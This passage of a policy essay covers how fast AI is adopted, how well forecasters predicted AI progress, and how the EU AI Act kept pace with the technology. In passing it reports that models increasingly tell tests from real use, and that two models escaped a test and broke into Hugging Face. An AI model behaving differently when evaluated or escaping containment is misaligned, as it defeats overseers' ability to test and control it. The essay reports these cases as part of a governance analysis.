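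By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were founding a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents, and the three researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They think institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the original essay had already called some regulation excessively cautious. They still hold its central claim that human and organisational change sets the pace.

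That claim has become harder to test. The guide calls the thesis "almost tautological" for people who share its view of how technology affects society, and it is hard to deny that AI has to be used before it changes an economy. But the forecast that this change will take decades also assumes that AI cannot do much of the reorganising, which we can't test against history because no earlier technology could do any. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes the same objection, arguing that gradual early effects don't make AI comparable to past technologies.

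### Fast users and resilience

Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who want to do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their reply to Thompson. An attacker doesn't have to train staff or satisfy regulators before using a new system, as a hospital does. For misuse, they rely on resilience, which they define, following Marchant and a co-author, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Resilience reduces the damage people suffer during the institutional lag without shortening it, much like Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that tolerate mistakes.

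Governments could guard against biological attacks, for example, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They prefer such measures to restricting access to powerful models, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and a society that relies on one safeguard is exposed when that safeguard fails.

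"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges a gap in its case. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which in the paper's view the US federal government is bad at providing. The strategy for coping with slow institutions therefore depends on those institutions performing well. Much of the strategy would be worth pursuing anyway, but a government that has failed to prepare for familiar risks may also waste the time that slow adoption provides.

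Like attackers, a start-up, a trading firm or an AI company using its own models can skip the slow stages and adopt new systems almost at once. This is hard to see in average adoption figures. If 99 firms take ten years to adopt a technology and one takes a single year, the average is 9.9 years, but the fast firm has a nine-year head start. It could use that time to buy its rivals or influence the rules that will later govern it.

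Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulators have dealt with reckless competition before, sector by sector. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. This is encouraging for markets where accidents are visible and a regulator can revoke permission. But the essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and a government or army that moved first could gain power that no regulator could take back.

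Countries may diverge in the same way. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, compare AI to the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe and turned a small difference in institutions into a large one. Lords in the east used their power to hold down wages and serfdom grew stronger, while workers in the west gained bargaining power and feudalism weakened. The United States and China hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and 2.2 billion people have no internet access. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge most if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated, and less if it advances slowly and spreads widely. They think slower progress would also give governments time to adapt and learn best practices from those furthest ahead.

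### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could endanger people through slow change, without a sudden leap in capability or an AI system that plots against them. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, so workers can bargain. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to keep those people fairly content.

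Suppose AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in one role after another. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and anyone who refuses may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Workers lose bargaining power as human labour becomes less necessary. A state that draws most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, somewhat like a state funded by oil. As people's incomes fall, so does their political influence, which makes it harder for them to defend their incomes. Eventually, people may still vote and own property but have little practical ability to change course.

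The two accounts start from a similar observation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a human must approve every AI decision, either the human tends to approve them without real scrutiny or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They expect the cost of mistakes to stop companies from giving up too much control. This seems right while AI systems make expensive errors that people can catch. It is less reassuring once the systems become reliable, because companies then lose their commercial reason to keep people involved, and protecting anyone's bargaining power was never part of that reason.

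Jobs can become scarce because firms hire fewer people, even if they lay no one off. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of change. A mass layoff makes headlines and may prompt a government to act, but a decline in graduate hiring involves no single event that people can point to. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions more time to respond but fewer events that would prompt them to do so.

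The argument has weak points. People who earn nothing can still vote, and many democracies pay substantial pensions to people who no longer work. Dependence on oil has also had very different effects in Norway and Saudi Arabia, so institutions that were already strong may survive citizens' loss of economic leverage. But the argument still changes how we should judge obstacles to AI adoption. A rule that only human judges may decide cases makes courts slower and more expensive, but it also keeps people necessary to one branch of government, so removing it for the sake of speed would also reduce their leverage.

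## How well experts and superforecasters have predicted AI

A law that takes three years to pass has to suit the AI that exists by then, so legislators depend on forecasts even if they don't seek them out. Accurate forecasts would make the delay much less harmful. Tournaments and surveys have collected AI forecasts for long enough that researchers can now check some of them. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, and superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting records, were further off than AI specialists.

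### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 20% is hard to call right or wrong, because it allows for both outcomes. Forecasting panels therefore collect many probabilities and score each one. The usual rule is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

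Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. Rules with this property are called proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus gives an example of an improper rule, which scores people by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, with higher scores being better. Someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely would score 0.68 on average by saying so and 0.80 by claiming to be certain.

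Panels ask forecasters to predict quantities as percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The panel scores this value with a penalty of 0.75 for each unit it is too high, or 0.25 for each unit it is too low. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving a value they think has a 25% chance of being too high.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". The questions were mostly about geopolitics, where dramatic change within a year or two is rare.

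### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI. They worked in four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of them concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems first achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned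 to what happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median domain expert expected the gold medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, five and ten years later than it happened.

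It is unclear how badly these numbers reflect on the forecasters, because unlikely things do happen. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If the results always happened together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The actual chances are somewhere between these extremes, which reflects badly on the superforecasters' forecasts and less badly on the experts'.

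Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Using the median forecast instead of an individual one improved accuracy considerably, but a median only corrects errors in different directions, and on AI most people erred in the same direction. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A government therefore can't yet use forecasters' accuracy about 2025 to decide whose forecasts about 2050 to trust.

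### What the panel's 2050 means

The institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 a year for full participation, can win prizes for accuracy, and typically spend 44 minutes on each survey.

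The people who agreed to join differed somewhat from those invited. Twenty-eight percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Reweighting the answers to match the invitees changed the results little, but it can correct only for recorded traits.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's most quoted dates, from a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Several conditions apply to these dates:

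- The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It must be on sale, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.
- More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.
- The dates assume that this happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely.

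The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chances fall to 40% and 60%, and the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to about 2057. These adjusted figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

The definition of the milestone matters even more. In the same survey, the median expert expected an AI model to succeed by 2030 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. That is twenty years before the same group's date for AGI. A newspaper could fairly report either date as when experts expect AI to do a professional's day of work, but the definition of AGI covers far more than programming. It requires AI to beat strong professionals at nearly everything they do at a desk, in every such job.

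Even the earlier date seems to have been too late. The panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. By November, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about a working week. If 80% horizons are still at least a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as they were in METR's original study, AI reached an 80% horizon of eight hours within about six months of the survey.

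### Mathematics overtakes the forecasts

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and people had solved only one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some doubters thought that language models could only apply known techniques, and that a solution would need an entirely new kind of AI.

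In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine ranked the proof well above any earlier one by an AI. TechSpot reported that up to 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours and produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The experts may still score well on two of their three forecasts. Under the panel's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave just 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", as it almost certainly will, he will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004,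 although AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question may also resolve as "no", because the Clay institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution.

The forecast for 2040 is the best evidence of what the experts believed about AI itself, since a two-year wait hardly affects it. They thought there was a 40% chance that AI would not even substantially help with any of the problems by 2040. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a solution to take many years. In June 2026, three months before the solution, the median date in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required publication in a journal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came much closer. In January 2025 he said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one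 of the problems and might need a year to a year and a half. A competitor produced a solution 20 months later.

### How some people changed their minds

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics, from failing to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem three years later.

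Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at. Both reward persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, and in both, researchers can check whether an idea works. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that AI has shown very little ability to come up with important new questions. Patel replies that AI companies care less about new theories than about which recipe trains a better model. That is fair, but checking a Lean proof takes little computation, while testing a new training method requires expensive experiments.

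Even this forecast doesn't imply that current models can take over office work. Patel (2026) rejects that idea in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, because the models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

Before the Navier–Stokes result, the forecasting writer Robert de Neufville had already changed his mind on a narrower question, whether language models could compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In 2025 he wrote that they could not. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. He had also doubted that language models could produce new insights, until they solved open mathematical problems. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the tournament leaderboard is public.

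Other people found the mathematics less decisive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own dates moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI research can keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute, and a proof about fluids does little to settle that. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

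Erdil was the sceptic in that debate, yet he expects much faster progress than the panel does. The median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% without that assumption. Erdil gives a 20% chance to a more demanding milestone by 2029. Some of the difference may be because the panel answered months before the Navier–Stokes result. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and nobody has scored their forecasts yet. It is impossible to know how many experts have changed their forecasts because of the result until the panel answers again.

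### Predictions that came too early

Other forecasters have overestimated AI. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists Hinton's prediction as one of four misses among five settled cases. The other three misses were forecasts about 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. The one correct forecast was of the Olympiad gold medal.

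A site that collects the loudest predictions will find many bad ones, so one in five doesn't show how often such people are right. Three of the four misses concerned people's work, while the hit was a contest with a clear score. This fits the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Forecasters seem to have put AI's progress on tests too late and its effects on workplaces too early, although a handful of cases can't establish such a pattern.

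### Is linear thinking to blame?

Psychologists have good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that people forecast badly because they take an "intuitive linear" view. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Adding the last yearly increase, 93, five more times gives only 613. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and neither did daily experience with growing quantities.

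Later experiments confirmed this exponential growth bias, but showed that it varies between people and can be reduced. In a study published in 2016, the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans perceived the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. Their participants did better after a warning about the bias, unlike those in 1975. The same year, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when given doubling times instead of growth rates.

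None of this shows that linear thinking caused the misses on AI. Skilled forecasters have time to work out growth on paper or in a spreadsheet. Mayland, for example, forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars by starting from 0.27% in late 2024 and doubling it every year, which gave 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Adding 0.27 percentage points a year would have given 1.9% in 2030.

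The MATH test is an even clearer counterexample. When researchers introduced it in March 2021, their best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Google's Minerva solved 50.3% in June 2022, the month the tournament opened. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% before the end of 2023. Anyone who thought linearly would have expected progress to continue at that pace, so the forecasters must have expected it to slow down.

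The same forecasters also overestimated some technologies that were supposed to grow quickly. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. This suggests that the forecasters don't underestimate fast growth in general.

The 2026 panel allows a rougher check. The 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and each group forecast both its length at the end of 2026 and the date when it would reach eight hours. The first forecast implies a pace, which one can continue either as a straight line or as steady doubling:

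| Group | Expected at end of 2026 | 8 hours by steady doubling | 8 hours by straight line | Group's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' dates fit linear thinking. The experts and especially the public gave dates later than even linear growth would imply, so they must have expected growth to slow in absolute terms. Comparing medians from two questions is crude, but it again suggests that linear thinking is at most part of the explanation.

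### Caution, definitions and new methods

Caution explains more, particularly for the superforecasters. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust that rate reluctantly. This works well on most questions. In the 2022 tournament, assuming no change and extending the current trend each beat individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The same habit hurt the superforecasters' AI forecasts, which gave the actual results less than half the probability that experts did. They seem to have learned from this, since their dates for AGI and the eight-hour tasks are now earlier than the experts'.

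Unclear definitions explain much of the confusion about long-range dates, though they can't explain the errors of 2022, because a test score or a gold medal leaves little room for interpretation. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, yet it is 69 years later.

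Professional question writers make such mistakes too. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* clarifies that the experts had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording but said the error did not affect its main findings.

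New methods probably explain much of the forecasting error that caution doesn't. The language models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 had learned to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024, almost two years after the tournament closed. Forecasters had no trend to extend for a method that didn't exist yet. They could only have assumed that researchers would find something, as they had before, and in 2022 that would have seemed less careful. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves depends on the same assumption. Teaching legislators about exponential growth would remove only some of their errors, because even with perfect calculations they would have to guess whether the next method will arrive before the law is in place.

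## The EU AI Act: writing a law while the technology changed

The drafters of the European Union's AI Act had to guess what AI would look like years later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a new kind of product, 19 months later, while negotiations continued. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### A law about uses

The European Commission built its proposal around what people use AI for, and the final Act keeps this structure. The Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, sorts uses into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets credit, but companies must manage the risks and let people oversee the system. Some other systems carry only disclosure duties, and most AI carries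 none.

This works for software with only one use. But a large language model can sort job applications, write poems or help with a cyberattack, so nobody can assign it a risk level based on what it is for. As Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out, the 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, and negotiators were still arguing about it in the final weeks of talks.

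An EU law needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT came out. It had already added some clauses on general-purpose systems, but left the actual duties to a later decision. Parliament's position of June 2023 went much further, and the deal that December included a separate chapter on general-purpose models. European Sources Online gives the dates of the negotiations, and the later ones come from the Act as amended in 2026:

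| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | 26 | 6 |
| Political deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
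| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

The institutional lag for general-purpose models was therefore 44 months, if a working response means enforceable rules. Negotiators agreed on the rules after only 12 months. The other 32 months went to formalities and to giving companies and officials time to prepare.

### Why 50-fold growth doesn't make a law 50 times out of date

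The EU AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. With a doubling time of seven months, the formula 2^(L/D) gives about 50-fold growth in the length of task AI can complete over that period, which roughly describes what happened between 2021 and 2024. If a law proposed today took equally long and the doubling time stayed at the 3.6 months reported in November 2026, task length would grow about 2,000-fold before the law entered into force.

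Neither figure measures how outdated the Act was, because some of its rules apply however capable a system is. The ban on social scoring covers a system whether or not it can work alone for a week, and a developer must still check its recruitment software for bias after the software improves. The gap in the 2021 proposal concerned products with no fixed purpose, and it would have existed even if task lengths had stopped growing on the day ChatGPT came out.

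Task length probably matters more for human oversight than for some other provisions, since a person can check a decision that took a minute much more easily than a week of an agent's work. The 2026 amendments also set up a list of codes for the types of AI that inspection bodies may assess, with agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". A catch-all category keeps a list from becoming obsolete, but it gives inspectors little idea of what to look for.

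### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk uses were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June.

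The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

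The Omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original Act. The same three institutions can evidently work much faster when the text is narrower and a deadline is close. But agreeing on a later date is much easier than agreeing on new duties, so eight months is closer to a minimum than to a typical duration.

### Where the years went

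For high-risk uses, the 79 months from proposal to application consist of 39 months to make the law, 24 months of planned preparation and 16 months of postponement. Technical change explains only a small part of this time.

Technological change had its clearest effect on the negotiations over general-purpose models. The deal came less than six months after Parliament's position, so those models could account for at most six of the 39 months, plus any time Parliament had spent on them earlier. The recitals of the Omnibus, which give the reasons for it, mention technological developments when they justify the new ban on sexual images. For the postponement, they cite delays in producing standards and guidance and in establishing national authorities.

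Harmonised standards matter because the Act is written in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy and what to document. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, before the Act was agreed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 41 months after the request. The others are still in development, and the Commission hasn't yet asked for any on general-purpose models.

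National governments were late too. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) notes that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025. Frontier models had little to do with this delay, since governments can name an office without understanding the latest model.

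The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. Verfassungsblog describes industry campaigns to keep the models behind products like ChatGPT out of the Act, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for them. The campaigns failed to remove the chapter on these models, though they may have weakened it.

The Omnibus is also part of a wider political programme. EU leaders have called for simpler rules, and a Council press release lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. In Parliament's debate, the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right wanted more simplification, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. Missing standards are a good reason for some delay, but they don't explain the political choice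 to ask less of business by softening companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

Some of the delay was deliberate, and a faster procedure would have had drawbacks. Nearly eight months passed between the deal of December 2023 and entry into force, while lawyers checked the text, translators put it into the EU's 24 official languages and both institutions voted. Citizens of 27 countries have to be able to read a law that binds them, and members of Parliament should see the final text before they vote on it, even though its substance was not supposed to change during this time. The 24-month preparation period gave companies time to change their products.

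### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The chapter on general-purpose models contains the part of the Act most exposed to technical change. All providers of such models must document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The negotiators chose training compute as the way to identify the systemic-risk models.

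Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute.

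As a trigger, compute has one big advantage over a test of dangerous capabilities, which can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers plan training runs well in advance, the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, so they know before the model is finished that it will cross the threshold.

For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that it uses for each token, and T is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, although the model competed with some of the best of its day.

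Models that use more compute when answering weaken the rule further. Producing one token takes about 2 × N operations, so a 500-token answer from a model of this size takes about 3.7 × 10^13. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts for governments, found that this technique had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The threshold counts the extra training that teaches a model to reason this way but not the compute it uses afterwards, so it would treat two companies running the same model alike even if one used a hundred times as much compute per question.

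Nearly everyone agrees that the threshold needs updating, but whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Suppose the leading model at the start of 2023 was trained with exactly 10^25 operations. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as Kwa and colleagues reported for leading models, the leader three years later used about 9 × 10^26. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models should therefore have risen about 90-fold. Suppose also that better algorithms doubled the value of each operation every year. After three years, a developer could have matched the 2023 model with about 1.25 × 10^24 operations, so a threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability should have fallen to an eighth.

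The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states the first of these aims, explaining that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". This makes sense if the greatest danger comes from capabilities nobody has seen before, but less so for a danger such as help with biological weapons, because a model that can provide such help doesn't become safer when a more advanced one appears.

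Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also supported a revision. So people who want less regulation and people who want better-aimed regulation can both call for an "update" to the rule.

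The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the leaders' training compute would roughly double in six months. The formal procedure is therefore fast enough to keep up, yet the threshold was still 10^25 two years after the Act entered into force. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had listed a review for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change and that tens of models would soon pass the threshold. Officials also have a legitimate reason to wait, because every change disrupts companies that have planned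 around the existing threshold.

### Rules that can change quickly

The EU has several ways to adjust its AI rules without starting again, and the faster ones tend to have less legal force or a narrower scope:

| Instrument | Who decides | Time | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | 41 months for the first | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of compliance |
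| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | About 9 months | Voluntary, no presumption of compliance |
| Amending regulation | Commission, Parliament and Council | 8 months for the Omnibus | Binding, can change anything in the Act |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | Binding, but only for details |

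Drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models was faster than legislating. It began in September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties applied. Companies that sign the code have an agreed way to meet those duties, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must find their own. The original Act allowed the Commission to make such a code binding across the EU, but the Omnibus removed this power.

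Delegated acts raise a question of legitimacy, because they let officials change rules that elected politicians wrote. In 2023 Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the high-risk list. The final Act mostly confines the Commission to adding new uses within eight existing areas, such as education and law enforcement. Verfassungsblog favoured the broader power, arguing that the right to object keeps democratic control intact. The right does preserve formal control, but to use it, members of Parliament would have to notice a technical change and organise a majority against it within a few months.

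In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and tenfold in a year. The safety report shows how quickly a yearly review can go out of date. In February 2026, it said that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, METR had measured a horizon six times as long by May.

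Xavier also recommends "if-then" rules, under which a stricter control starts automatically once a model shows a certain capability. A legislature could then agree on the response years in advance without predicting when the capability will appear. This seems better in principle than a fixed compute threshold, but it works only if tests can detect the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests might miss a dangerous capability that should trigger the rule. Xavier's framework is also a synthesis of other people's work, and nobody has tried it yet.

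In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand access to general-purpose models, order changes and fine providers. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A month before the Commission gained these powers, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Faster procedures would not have helped much, because the officials didn't know that anything had happened.

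### When waiting improves a rule

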